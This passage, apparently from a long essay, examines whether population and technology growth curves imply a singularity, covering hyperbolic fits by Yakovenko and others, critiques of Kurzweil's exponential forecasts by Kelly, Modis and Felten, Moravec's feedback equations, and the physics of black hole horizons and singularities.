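The physicist Victor Yakovenko went back to the question with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, plots the inverse of the population, 1/N, against time. On such a chart a hyperbola becomes a straight line sloping down to zero, which it reaches on the blow-up date. He found that no single curve covers the whole of history:

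| Period | Form that fits | Blow-up date if continued |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 3000 BCE | exponential, doubling about every 1,900 years | never |
| 3000 BCE to 1700 CE | between exponential and hyperbolic | 3130 |
| 1700 to 2000 | close to hyperbolic | 2030 |
| after 2000 | bends away from the hyperbola | none |

For the second period, Yakovenko used the equation dN/dt = N/T + N²/C, where T and C are constants. While N is small, the first term dominates and growth is nearly exponential. Once N is large, the second term dominates and the population curve approaches a blow-up. The third period follows the same equation with new constants, and the coefficient of the N² term roughly quadruples around 1693. He attributes this increase to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

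His date of 2030 looks like a confirmation of 2026, but someone who had his equation and data in 1700 would have predicted a blow-up in 3130, which is hard to reconcile with the remark about Elizabeth I. The fit for the third period is also looser than it looks. Without his correction for the slowdown, his hyperbola gives 8.5 billion people in 2000, when there were about 6.2 billion. That gap looks small on a chart of 1/N, which squeezes large populations together near zero.

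The date also depends on the exponent. Yakovenko reports that the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted population data up to 2000 with three different blow-up dates and got k = 0.88 for 2030, 1.01 for 2040 and 1.14 for 2050. Yakovenko regards all three as consistent with a simple hyperbola, given the scatter in the data, and could rule out the later dates only by adding the years after 2000 and his own formula for the slowdown. The web page *End of the world in 2026?*, which lets readers adjust the curve, suggests 2100 with k = 1.17 as another reasonable fit. The ±5.5 years in the 1960 paper is therefore too narrow. It covers only the scatter of one collection of estimates around one assumed form of curve.

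### From population to output

Michael Kremer published the best-known economic version of this feedback in 1993, in a paper that covers population from one million BC to 1990. He assumed that every person has the same chance of inventing something, that everyone can use an invention once it exists, and that for most of history population rose to whatever level technology could feed. It follows that the population's growth rate is proportional to its size. In his data, the annual growth rate rose by about half a percentage point for each additional billion people, very near the 0.56 that the 1960 curve implies.

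Kremer's second test compares the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from one another when the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC. If more people produce more ideas, technology should have advanced faster in the regions with room for more people. By 1500 the Old World had the densest population and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, with Australia and Tasmania far behind. Four regions are a very small sample, and they differed in more than size. One can also object that inventions have clustered in particular places and periods, such as ancient Greece and Song China, and not wherever the most people lived. Still, the comparison gives the mechanism some support that doesn't depend on fitting a curve.

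In the same 2001 paper, Johansen and Sornette applied blow-up curves to population, world output and long series of stock prices. All three had grown faster than exponentially over the long run, and they were compatible with a shared blow-up date of about 2052, give or take ten years. Johansen and Sornette expected a change of regime around then rather than infinite values, and noted that population growth had already peaked some 80 years before that date.

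These fits assume that the data follow one smooth curve and that every departure from it is noise. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses a model in which random shocks feed into growth itself, so a good century gives the next one a higher starting point. Roodman could then measure how surprising each observation was, given the earlier ones. Fitted to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE, the model gave a median blow-up date in the 2040s. But during the Industrial Revolution output grew faster than the model predicted, and in recent decades it grew more slowly. Such runs of misses suggest that the model leaves out something systematic.

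Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), objected that the old data are too poor to support any of this. Estimates of ancient population are partly guesswork, and estimates of ancient output also require guessing incomes. A series of exponentials, with a jump in the growth rate when farming spread and another when industry did, would produce much the same data points as a hyperbola. The estimates compiled by the US Census Bureau range from 1 to 10 million people for 10,000 BCE and from 170 to 400 million for the year 1, so the population could have doubled anywhere from four to nearly nine times in between. Because the average growth rate is uncertain by a factor of two, we cannot tell from these data whether the rate rose smoothly or in a step.

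Yakovenko's periods partly support both sides. They show exponential growth at first and an abrupt change around 1700, but rising growth rates within the later periods.

Ed Felten made a much broader claim in the post for Princeton CITP, that "virtually nothing in the natural or human world" grows super-exponentially over time. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that this seemed mistaken. He agreed that world output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950, but said that the population growth rate had earlier risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1% and then 1%.

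Christiano's argument is stronger than Felten's, and Garfinkel's objection doesn't change that, because growth rates that rise in steps are still rising. Yakovenko estimates that if the exponential growth of the years before 3000 BCE had continued, about 0.2 billion people would be alive today, one-fortieth of the actual number. Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011), in *The singularity as a phase transition (extended abstract)*, also rejected exponential growth in all six of the long records they examined of progress in storing, transmitting and processing information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. A hyperbola fitted better than Kurzweil's double exponential more often than not.

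Christiano did not expect growth rates to rise forever. He thought the open question was whether growth could reach 10% or 100% a year before technology or resources ran out. That depends partly on whether AI could supply the researchers that population growth no longer does.

### A date by which something must change

Nagy and colleagues use the 1960 paper as their example of a blow-up date that serves as a deadline by which a different pattern of growth must replace the current one. On this reading, the 1960 forecast was correct, because population left the curve well before November 2026. An exponential fit to the same data would have set no deadline.

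The date t* was also a very late deadline for the population to leave the curve. Growth fell below the curve's rate some fifty years earlier, and the limits of human reproduction alone would have ended the hyperbola by about 2002. Yakovenko similarly suggests that growth cannot keep accelerating once its timescale approaches a human lifespan. That limit is a better guide than t* to when a population must leave the curve, but it comes from knowledge of how people live and reproduce, not from the fit.

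The growth that von Foerster and his students fitted is compatible with all four of the following forecasts, so the fit did not help predict what would come next. Yakovenko assumes that the curve rounds off into a symmetrical peak, with a maximum of 8.23 billion in 2030 and a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. On the United Nations' figures, the population is already above that maximum and is still growing at about 0.8% a year, twice the rate his formula gives for 2026. (He used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower.) The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza rounded off the same hyperbola differently and got a population that levels out. The United Nations forecasts a peak of 10.3 billion in the 2080s, which Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026) repeated in July. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, according to 红星新闻, expect 9 billion in 2056 and then a decline.

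## Exponential growth has no special point

An exponential has no blow-up date, unlike the hyperbola that von Foerster fitted to population. It also has no milder feature that could serve as a singularity, such as a date on which growth takes off, because every part of the curve has the same shape.

The proof takes one line. For any growth rate k and any number of years s,

e^(k(t+s)) = e^(ks) × e^(kt).

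Moving s years along the exponential curve e^(kt) multiplies its height by e^(ks), a number that does not depend on t. This has the same effect as changing the vertical scale. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, its values from year 20 to year 30 are its values from year 0 to year 10 multiplied by 1,048,576. Plotted in units of 1,048,576, the later decade looks identical to the earlier one. So if one date on the curve matters more than another, the reason must come from outside the curve.

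Exponentials are the only smooth growth curves for which a shift in time is equivalent to multiplying by a constant. Suppose that shifting a curve f by s years multiplies it by a factor c(s), so that f(t + s) = c(s) × f(t). Differentiating with respect to s and then setting s = 0 gives f′(t) = c′(0) × f(t), which is the growth equation with r = 1. Shifting a hyperbola changes its blow-up date, which multiplying by a constant cannot do. This is why the time left before a hyperbola blows up can be worked out from its current growth rate. An exponential has the same growth rate on every date, so the rate cannot be used to work out a position on the curve.

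### The "knee" belongs to the chart

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil wrote that technological change was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable. He illustrated this by plotting an exponential over ten units of time and marking the knee with an arrow.

The knee of the curve can be defined as the point where it climbs at 45 degrees on a square chart whose vertical axis runs from zero to the last value. For a quantity that doubles every year, on a chart N years wide, the knee is at year N − log₂(0.693 × N).

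| Width of chart | Value at the top | Knee | Height of the curve at year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1,024 | year 7.2 | the top |
| 20 years | 1,048,576 | year 16.2 | a thousandth of the way up |
| 40 years | about 1.1 trillion | year 35.2 | a billionth of the way up |

All three charts show the same quantity. Year 10 is at the steep end of the first chart and in the flat part of the other two. The knee moves in the same way under any other definition that depends on how the curve looks, such as the point where it reaches a tenth of the chart's height. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis makes the same point about the vertical scale in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), and adds that a logarithmic chart has no knee.

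Kurzweil's parables show how a limit on growth can create a special date. In one, lily pads that double every few days cover less than 1% of a lake when its owner leaves on holiday. Seven doublings later, they cover all of it and have killed the fish. That date depends on the size of the lake, and on a lake 1,000 times larger the same pads would need about ten more doublings to cover it.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) tells the other parable, in which the inventor of chess asks for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The first half of the board takes about 4 billion grains, one large field's worth, and the whole board takes 18 million trillion. Kurzweil wrote that computers had doubled in performance slightly more than 32 times since the Second World War, so computing too was entering the second half of the board. But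 the 32nd square is halfway only because a chessboard has 64 squares, and computing has no fixed number of doublings.

### Growth in the rate of growth

Kurzweil derived his "double" exponential from a "law of accelerating returns". The law starts from a feedback loop in which each stage of an evolutionary process uses the more capable methods the previous stage produced. He added that people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which raises the growth rate itself. He argued that when one method reaches its limits, another replaces it. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and computing to keep growing by other means.

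His main evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The computing speed that $1,000 would buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote in 2001.

For a double exponential, log A grows like e^(ct). Moving s years along the curve multiplies log A by e^(cs), so the argument about plain exponentials applies to log A. On a logarithmic chart, a double exponential looks like an exponential on an ordinary chart, with a knee that moves when the chart is widened. Its growth rate also grows exponentially, so there is no particular date when that rate takes off.

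A double exponential does have one distinctive date, when the quantity grows exactly as fast as its own growth rate does. By Kurzweil's figures, the doubling time fell from three years to one in about 70 years, so the growth rate doubled roughly every 45 years. Computing itself would have had the same doubling time around 1755. That date is far outside the data and almost certainly means nothing, but in any case it is in the past.

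The same self-similarity undermines one of Kurzweil's best-known claims. He thought that the rate of technical progress was doubling every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. If the rate doubles smoothly every decade, any century contains about 14,800 years of progress at the rate of its first year, so someone in 1900 could have said the same about the twentieth century. Kurzweil's higher figure seems to come from giving each decade the rate it reaches at its end.

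### How a threshold becomes a date

An exponential curve has no point that marks a special date, so a forecaster who wants a date has to choose a level and calculate when the curve will reach it. Kurzweil was open about making this choice. In a Q&A about his book, he wrote "I set the date for the Singularity" as 2045, on the criterion that the nonbiological intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

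*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, reconstructs the calculation. Kurzweil assumed that all living human brains together perform about 10^26 calculations per second. He expected that by the early 2030s $1,000 would buy about 10^17 calculations per second and the world would spend about $1 trillion a year on computing. That is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new computers would add about 10^26 calculations per second, as much as all human brains. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10^26, and each year's new computers would add 10^35, a billion times as much as all human brains.

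Kurzweil did not date the Singularity to the early 2030s, because he thought that matching human capacity would not yet expand our intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts found it unclear why not, and why the threshold should be a billion times human capacity. That threshold could serve as an upper limit, a level by which something disruptive must already have happened, but 2045 would then be the latest date for the disruption, not the expected one.

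If the doubling time is T, making the threshold F times higher delays the crossing by T × log₂F. A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, so at one doubling a year, a threshold of a trillion moves the date to 2055. Kurzweil's projection was steeper, rising from 10^26 to 10^35 between about 2032 and 2045. That takes 30 doublings, or one every five months. The growth he reported in 2024 was slower. A dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation, which is 13.5 doublings in about 18 years, or one every 16 months.

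| Doubling time | Threshold 1,000 times lower | Threshold 1,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months (Kurzweil's projection) | 2041 | 2049 |
| 12 months | 2035 | 2055 |
| 16 months (2005 to about 2023) | 2032 | 2058 |

The table assumes that the original threshold is reached in 2045 and varies only the threshold. Growth has been slower in recent decades, which would also push back the 2045 date. AI Impacts noticed a smaller gap in Kurzweil's argument. He counts only the computers made in one year, not all those in use. If production doubles every year and machines last, the total in use is about twice one year's production, so counting them all moves the date only one year earlier.

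By contrast, the r = 2 curve that blows up in year 10 reaches 1,000 in year 9.99 and a million less than four days later. It passes every higher threshold within the next five and a half minutes. Someone who had established such a curve could choose almost any large threshold and get nearly the same date. On an exponential, the date depends as much on the choice of threshold as on the growth rate.

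Kurzweil kept 2045 in his 2024 book but described the event differently, as a merger with AI that adds millions of times the computing power of our biological brains. If everyone received a million-fold increase, the total would be a million times present human intelligence, which is a thousandth of the 2005 threshold. The two descriptions measure slightly different things, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but with yearly doubling, the lower threshold should be reached about ten years earlier.

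In the *Epilogue* of his 2005 book, Kurzweil wrote that the Singularity, which he forecast for 2045, "does not achieve infinite levels of computation, memory, or any other measurable attribute". He put the capacity of the universe at about 10^90 calculations per second. Starting from 10^35 in 2045, a yearly doubling would reach that limit in about 180 years, so the exponential would have to end by then even if the speed of light did not slow the expansion.

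A few lines later he weakened the distinction. He speculated that if our intelligence spread into other universes, it could eventually exceed any finite level, and added, "That's exactly what we can say for singularities in mathematical functions." But a rising straight line also eventually exceeds any finite level, without becoming infinite at any finite time.

### Always near

One of Kurzweil's charts, "Countdown to Singularity", does contain a date. It plots major events in biological and technological evolution, from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the events form a fairly straight line.

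The line ended about 30 years before the book appeared. In September 2005 Kevin Drum, a *Washington Monthly* writer who agreed with much of the book, extended it to the previous month. The extended line implied that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart, and Drum asked why they weren't.

The writer Kevin Kelly took this further in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay on his website The Technium. Kelly argued that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800, and that charts drawn when people built the first cities or invented radio would also have put it in their own time. He made a similar argument about exponentials on ordinary charts, where the steep part is always at the end. The essay includes drawings by Philip Winston in which each ten-year extension flattens the part that had looked vertical.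 Kelly concluded that the singularity is a phantom that appears whenever someone looks back along an exponential.

He was right about both charts, but for different reasons. The ordinary chart has no special point, and the countdown chart has one only because of how its axes are defined. A line rising at 45 degrees on the countdown chart means that the wait from each event to the next is a fixed share of the time from that event to the present. If the share is a half, an event 1,000 years ago is followed by one 500 years ago, then 250, then 125, and infinitely many events fit in before today. The waits again add up to D/(1 − q), so the finite-time blow-up falls on the day the chart is drawn.

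Modis published a list of 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet, which he had compiled by combining lists from many sources. They allow a test of Kelly's claim about Franklin. On average, each interval uses up about half (53%) of the time between the milestone and the year 2000. Here are the later ones, counted back from 2000 and then from 1800:

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next | Share of the time to 2000 | Share of the time to 1800 |
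|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel and writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% | 52% |
| Democracy, city-states | 2,437 | 997 | 41% | 45% |
| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | 1,440 | 901 | 63% | 73% |
| Printing press | 539 | 316 | 59% | 93% |
| Steam engine | 223 | 123 | 55% | – |
| Radio, modern physics | 100 | 50 | 50% | – |

When years are counted back from 1800 instead of today, the milestones still come faster and faster as they approach that date. A shift of 200 years makes almost no difference for events thousands or millions of years ago, so nearly all of the line stays in place. Yet the next milestone after the steam engine, which Modis's dates put in 1777, came 123 years later.

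Kurzweil defended the line by pointing out that fifteen lists of events, including those of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, produce it. But all of these lists are recent, and they share a point of view. Modis, whose data underlie several of Kurzweil's charts, suspected that events crowd toward the present because we remember recent ones better. Someone had told him that he should have included Facebook, and he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would know what it was. He also listed weaknesses in the data, including a set of dates he had guessed himself.

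Modis also extended the milestones forward. If the change each one brings keeps growing by the same factor from one milestone to the next, the next five should have come in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. In 2022 they would have been six days apart, and infinitely many would have followed in less than a year. He called this an exponential fit, which is true when it is plotted against the number of the milestone, but against calendar time it blows up at a finite date that has already passed.

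### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil answered Drum by email and Kelly in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* in May 2006 (Kurzweil, 2006). He accepted Kelly's mathematical point, writing that an exponential "looks the same everywhere", but said that infinity was irrelevant because he was making a comparison with a black hole's event horizon. He called the extension of the countdown chart "utterly invalid", arguing that a line can be extended only if the time axis is linear and one has checked that the growth will not run into a limit. The chart was meant to show that evolution had accelerated in the past.

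He was right that a logarithmic axis of "years ago" cannot continue into the future. But Drum had extended the line only across three decades that had already happened, and the trend did not hold there. And if the chart shows only past acceleration, it is not a countdown, despite its title.

Kurzweil's alternative was to plot the time each major shift takes on a logarithmic axis against ordinary calendar time, so that an exponential appears as a straight line. He thought these times were halving every decade, but that can describe only a recent stretch. By his own account, a major shift took a century or two around the year 1000 and a few years in 2001. If the times had halved every decade throughout the twentieth century, a shift in 1900 would have taken about 3,000 years. So the long history he describes isn't a plain exponential, and using a linear time axis doesn't determine which faster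 curve it is.

Kurzweil's stronger reply was that perfectly smooth growth can still become explosive when it reaches "transformative levels". When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the internet grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million. Both increases took three doublings and look identical on a logarithmic chart, but the second transformed society.

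This is a good argument for thresholds. The later doublings mattered more because 80 million nodes is large compared with the number of people who might use a network. That number of people comes from outside the curve, as the size of the lake does for the lily pads. So each technology has its own thresholds, probably several, and someone has to find each one by studying what the technology does. The argument is no reason to expect one date on which everything changes, or to treat a factor of a billion as more special than any other.

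The consequences can also shrink relative to the growth. In a second post for Princeton CITP, Ed Felten argued that the ten-billion-fold improvement in computing had not changed the nature of human existence. He thought that each doubling did less than the last for things people value for themselves, such as health. Even the linear rise in chess programs' ratings took exponentially growing computing power. The health example, from 2018, looks weaker now that AI systems help design drugs. But Felten identified the step missing from Kurzweil's argument, a separate account of how much each doubling of computing power is worth.

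Kelly has since moved towards the idea of a threshold. When he reissued the essay in 2026, a reader objected that a phase transition, such as water freezing, is a change in the rules, not a rate. The temperature can fall smoothly while the water turns to ice. Kelly agreed and admitted he had conflated phase transitions with an intelligence explosion. He now thinks a phase transition could come "any day now", long before any singularity in the sense of runaway growth. This is compatible with his original argument, since the freezing point is a property of water, not of its temperature curve.

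### Moravec's equations

Between 1999 and 2003 Kurzweil also discussed the mathematics with Vinge and with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who, like them, had forecast machines more intelligent than people. Moravec showed him a simple pair of equations whose solution reaches infinity in a finite time.

Let W be the world's knowledge and V the speed of its computers. Moravec supposed that speed is the exponential of knowledge, V = e^W, so that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed by the same factor. Computers in turn produce knowledge in proportion to their speed, so dW/dt = V. Combining the two gives dW/dt = e^W, and the solution is

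W = −log(−t), V = −1/t,

where t counts years from the blow-up date and is negative before it. Since dV/dt = V × dW/dt = V², the speed follows the r = 2 equation exactly.

The result depends on how speed increases with knowledge, W. If speed were proportional to W, the same loop would give a plain exponential. If speed were proportional to W·log W, just short of what a blow-up requires, the loop would give a double exponential. Kurzweil preferred a double exponential, which he explained by the growing resources that people devote to computing. Resources that grow independently of the computers' output can speed up progress without ever producing an infinity, whereas in Moravec's equations that output feeds back into the computers' speed.

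Moravec and Kurzweil agreed that they could not choose between their curves from the data. Kurzweil gave doubling times of three years around 1930, two years around 1958 and one year in 2001. These figures fit a doubling time that halves every 45 years, which gives a double exponential and predicts 1.9 years for 1958. They fit about equally well a doubling time that falls linearly to zero around 2036, which gives a blow-up with r of about 1.04 and predicts 2.2 years for 1958. Both curves fail after 2001, since they require an average doubling time of less than ten months between 2005 and 2023, and the actual figure was about 16 months. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil presented the trend in computing as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic chart, which is a plain exponential.

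Plain exponential growth in the past doesn't rule out Moravec's mechanism either. Until recently, people produced nearly all the knowledge that improved computers. If they contribute a constant amount H per year, then dW/dt = H + V, and the speed follows dV/dt = HV + V². This has the same form as Yakovenko's population equation, so the speed grows almost exponentially until the computers' own contribution becomes large. If the speed doubles every year at first, the computers' contribution matches the human one only a year before the blow-up, and ten years before the blow-up the growth rate is only 0.1% above its early value, a difference no one could detect in real data.

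These equations are very crude. In them, ideas never get harder to find, nothing has to be manufactured, and the human contribution stays fixed. They still show that a long straight line on a logarithmic chart is weak evidence about what happens once a new feedback becomes important. Evidence about that feedback, such as how much computers contribute to improving computers, would be more useful than a better fit to past growth.

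Kurzweil called the question of a true mathematical singularity a side issue. That is fair for his argument, because he needs only very large numbers. But it means his forecast has to depend on a threshold.

### The S-curve objection

Modis's main objection is that no real exponential lasts. Natural growth follows an S-curve, he argues, and the simplest kind is the logistic,

X(t) = M/(1 + e^(−a(t − t₀))),

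where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and a the steepness. Early on the curve is almost exactly exponential, and later it levels off. Unlike an exponential, it does have a special date, which is the midpoint t₀, when growth is fastest in absolute terms.

Modis tried to show that the ceiling is close. An exponential exceeds its matching S-curve by 15% when the S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, which he considered the point where people can no longer confuse the two. He used cases such as American oil production to place Kurzweil's "knee" at between 7% and 13% of the ceiling. He concluded that any trend supposed to lead to a singularity had at most a 14-fold increase left.

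If a trend has not yet departed from an exponential, it must be below about 13% of its ceiling, but it could be anywhere below that. At least a seven-fold increase therefore remains, but the observation sets no upper limit on further growth. Kurzweil announced the knee of the curve in 2005, and computing power per dollar has since risen 11,200-fold.

A ceiling is also hard to estimate from early data. Modis fitted an S-curve to world population from 1900 to 2009, and it levels off below 10 billion. He fitted another to the past two thousand years, and it levels off at 1,750 billion around 2700. He also expected the share of people online outside the United States and the European Union to stop at 33% for a decade or so before any new wave of growth. By 2024, about two-thirds of the world's people were online.

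Kurzweil accepts that exponentials end. He expects each method of computing to follow its own S-curve and a new method to take over, until computing approaches physical limits far above present levels. Modis replies that a chain of S-curves lies within a larger S-curve that also levels off. Both positions are coherent. Kurzweil and Modis disagree about how much room for growth remains, which we cannot learn from a fitted curve. A technology's limits depend on its physics, its costs and the uses people find for it.

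## Event horizon and singularity are two parts of a black hole

In his 2006 reply to Kelly, Kurzweil compared the future to the event horizon of a black hole, whereas Vinge had used the centre for his comparison in 1983. The horizon and the centre have nearly opposite properties, so it matters which one a forecaster means.

### What happens at the horizon

The event horizon of a black hole that doesn't spin is a sphere of radius

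R = 2GM/c²,

where M is the mass, G the gravitational constant and c the speed of light. This comes to about 3 km for the mass of the Sun. The black hole at the centre of the Milky Way has the mass of about 4.3 million Suns, so its horizon has a radius of about 13 million km.

Newton's theory gives the same radius, as the distance at which the escape speed equals the speed of light. But in Newton's theory, light would rise some way before falling back, and a rocket could climb out slowly with its engine running. In general relativity, everything inside the horizon must move toward the centre, just as it must move forward in time, so nothing there can move outward even for a moment.

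Someone falling freely feels no weight, only the difference between the pull on their feet and the pull on their head. At the horizon, this difference is inversely proportional to the square of the black hole's mass. For a black hole of ten Suns, the difference across a two-metre body is about 20 million times the Earth's gravity, so the person dies well before reaching the horizon. For the Milky Way's central black hole, it is about a ten-thousandth of the Earth's gravity, which the person would not notice.

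A distant observer, however, never sees the faller cross the horizon. The faller's light takes longer and longer to escape and loses energy on the way, so the faller seems to slow down, redden and fade. As the faller nears the horizon of the Milky Way's central black hole, the wavelength of the arriving light doubles about once a minute. After about 20 minutes, light emitted as visible light arrives as radio waves.

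Infinitely many doublings can thus occur before the crossing by the observer's clock, and all of them fit into a finite time on the faller's watch. The same thing happened when a change of time variable turned a finite-time blow-up into an ordinary exponential.

### An infinity that disappeared

Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 formula for the space around a spherical mass contains the factor 1/(1 − R/x), where x measures distance from the centre. The factor becomes infinite at x = R, the horizon, and physicists long argued about what that meant. Longitude has a similar defect at the North Pole, where all the meridians meet. A person walking past the pole at close range changes longitude very quickly, even though the surface there is ordinary.

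Georges Lemaître recognised in 1933 that the infinity at the horizon was also a defect of the coordinates. In 1958 David Finkelstein used coordinates that run smoothly through the horizon and showed that things can cross it in only one direction.

To tell a real infinity from one caused by a bad choice of coordinates, physicists calculate a measure of curvature that is the same in all coordinates. For a black hole that doesn't spin, one such measure is 12R²/x⁶, where R is the radius of the horizon and x is the radial coordinate. At the horizon this equals 12/R⁴, which is finite and is smaller for larger black holes. The curvature singularity is at x = 0, where the measure is infinite.

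### The future decides where the horizon is

The event horizon is the boundary of the region from which light never escapes. Because "never" covers the whole future, the horizon's position today depends on what will fall in later. Ashtekar and Krishnan (2025), in *Quasi-Local Black Hole Horizons*, describe a horizon that forms and grows in flat space, where nothing is happening yet, because a shell of radiation will later collapse there.

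Suppose the shell carries as much energy as the Milky Way's black hole. The horizon starts as a point at the centre while the shell is still 25 million km away, and expands at the speed of light until it meets the shell 42 seconds later. Someone at the centre is inside the horizon from the moment it forms. The shell reaches them about 85 seconds later, and they can't know it is coming, because no signal travels faster than the shell. They can't feel its gravity either, because that cancels out everywhere inside the shell.

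An existing horizon also grows before new matter reaches it, though usually by very little. If the Milky Way's black hole were about to double its mass by swallowing such a shell, its horizon would already be 1% larger about eight minutes before the shell reached it.

No local experiment can find an event horizon. *Physical observability of horizons* (2014) explains that a measurement at a single point cannot detect any horizon, because space-time looks flat on a small enough scale. A laboratory of finite size can detect an apparent horizon, which is roughly a surface where light aimed outward makes no progress at that moment. According to *Black Holes Inside and Out 2024* (2024), only "omniscient super observers" could detect an event horizon. People who simulate colliding black holes track other surfaces while the simulation runs and locate the event horizon afterward.

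### The end of the fall

Someone who has crossed the horizon cannot steer around the singularity, because it lies in their future. If the black hole doesn't spin, they can survive no longer than πGM/c³, which is about 67 seconds for the one at the center of the Milky Way. Someone who falls into it from far away without an engine has about 28 seconds. Lewis and Kwan (2007), in *No Way Back*, calculated that a rocket can generally lengthen the fall, up to the πGM/c³ maximum. The popular claim that struggling always shortens the fall is true only for someone already on the longest path, which starts from rest at the horizon. Urbański (2024), in *Prolonging The Inevitable*, noted that a few textbooks also describe this wrongly or misleadingly.

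For someone who falls from far away, the distance from the centre satisfies x³ = (9/2)GMτ², where τ is the time left. The difference in pull per metre of height is 2GM/x³, which equals 4/(9τ²). The mass cancels, so the last seconds are the same in every such black hole:

| Time left | Difference in pull across two metres |
|---|---|
| 28 seconds (horizon of the Milky Way's black hole) | 0.0001 of the Earth's gravity |
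| 3 seconds | 0.01 |
| 0.3 seconds | 1 |
| 0.03 seconds | 100 |
| 0.003 seconds | 10,000 |

This is a finite-time blow-up with a growth exponent of 1.5. The time is measured on the falling person's own watch, and people who fall in at different times reach the blow-up at different times. The table shows nothing special at the horizon.

### What Penrose proved

These calculations assume a perfectly round black hole. Before 1965 some physicists suspected that the singularity resulted from this symmetry, and that in a real, lumpy collapse the matter would miss the centre and fly apart again. Roger Penrose showed that lumpiness does not prevent a singularity.

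Penrose's theorem starts from a closed surface that sends out a flash of light. Normally the light going outward forms a growing front and the light going inward a shrinking one. Inside a black hole both fronts can shrink, and Penrose called such a surface trapped. He assumed that a trapped surface exists, that energy is never negative in a way that would let gravity spread light out, that space is infinite, and that its state at one time determines everything that follows.

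Let A be the rate at which a front's area is shrinking, as a share of the area, and let s measure progress along the light ray. Gravity makes dA/ds at least A²/2. This is the growth equation with r = 2, so A rises from its starting value A₀ to infinity by the time s reaches 2/A₀. For a front that is initially shrinking at 10% per unit, this happens within 20 units. The infinity is harmless in itself, because it only means that neighbouring rays cross, as they do at the focus of a lens.

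Once rays have crossed, they no longer lie on the edge of the region that the flash can affect. If every ray could continue to its crossing point, that edge would be closed and finite. But Penrose showed that the edge would have to fill all of space, which is infinite. So at least one ray must end before its crossing point.

The theorem shows that some path through space-time ends after a finite length and that the theory cannot continue it. It does not show that curvature becomes infinite there or what happens to matter. The infinite curvature at x = 0 comes from the particular solution for a round black hole.

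Physicists usually take the infinity to mean that general relativity, which leaves out quantum theory, fails there. About 10^−43 seconds before the freely falling traveller reaches the singularity, curvature becomes strong enough that quantum effects of gravity should matter. Hut writes that physicists use "singularity" as shorthand for an unknown inner core, which a better theory will show is not singular.

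Surveys are compatible with this but don't settle it. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from 1,675 people, mostly through the American Physical Society's *Physics Magazine*. The most popular answer about the fate of infalling matter was "ends in a singularity", but only 40.5% chose it. In *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (Chen, Halper and Afshordi, 2025), 29% of respondents at a black hole conference chose that answer, and another 38% chose one of three alternatives. One alternative was the fuzzball, an idea from string theory in which a tangle of strings replaces the empty interior, so someone falling in might well notice something at the surface. Neither survey asked whether the infinity is real, and someone who answered "singularity" may have meant the word in Hut's sense.

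### Which part did the forecasters borrow?

Vinge's choice of the centre fits his later definition of a singularity as a point where our models must be discarded, because general relativity fails at the centre. The theory still works at the horizon, so physicists can calculate what happens to someone who has crossed it, even though no signal from inside can ever reach us to confirm the result.

Kurzweil was aware of this and wrote that we can use our intelligence to infer what life is like inside a horizon, and that we can similarly make meaningful statements about the world after the Singularity. But this weakens the comparison, because we reason about any future, even next week, without receiving signals from it.

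Kurzweil also got the physics wrong when he wrote that densities at the horizon are not infinite but "merely large enough" to make it difficult to see past. The horizon can be empty space, as it is in the collapsing shell, and *Black holes in general relativity* (2009) stresses that an event horizon implies nothing about the strength of gravity there. The average density, which is the mass divided by the volume of a sphere of the horizon's radius, can also be low. For the black hole in the galaxy M87, which has about 6.5 billion times the Sun's mass, it is less than the density of air. In his next paragraph, Kurzweil gives a better reason why we can't see past the horizon, which is that gravity prevents information from getting out.

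The mistake matters because a region of very high density sounds like the steep part of a growth chart, with a great deal of change packed into a short time. A horizon is not a place where anything piles up. Its actual features transfer to technology as follows:

| Feature of a black hole | Counterpart in technology | Does an exponential trend have it? |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed boundary | A definite date, the same for everyone | No, someone has to choose a threshold |
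| One-way passage | After that date nobody can stop or undo the change | No, a trend can slow down or end |
| Nothing felt at the crossing | The date passes like any other | Yes, but this is true of every date on the curve |
| Different views from inside and outside | Outsiders never see anyone cross | No, everybody lives through the same dates |
| An unavoidable end within a finite time | One outcome, with a deadline | No, that would take something like a finite-time blow-up |

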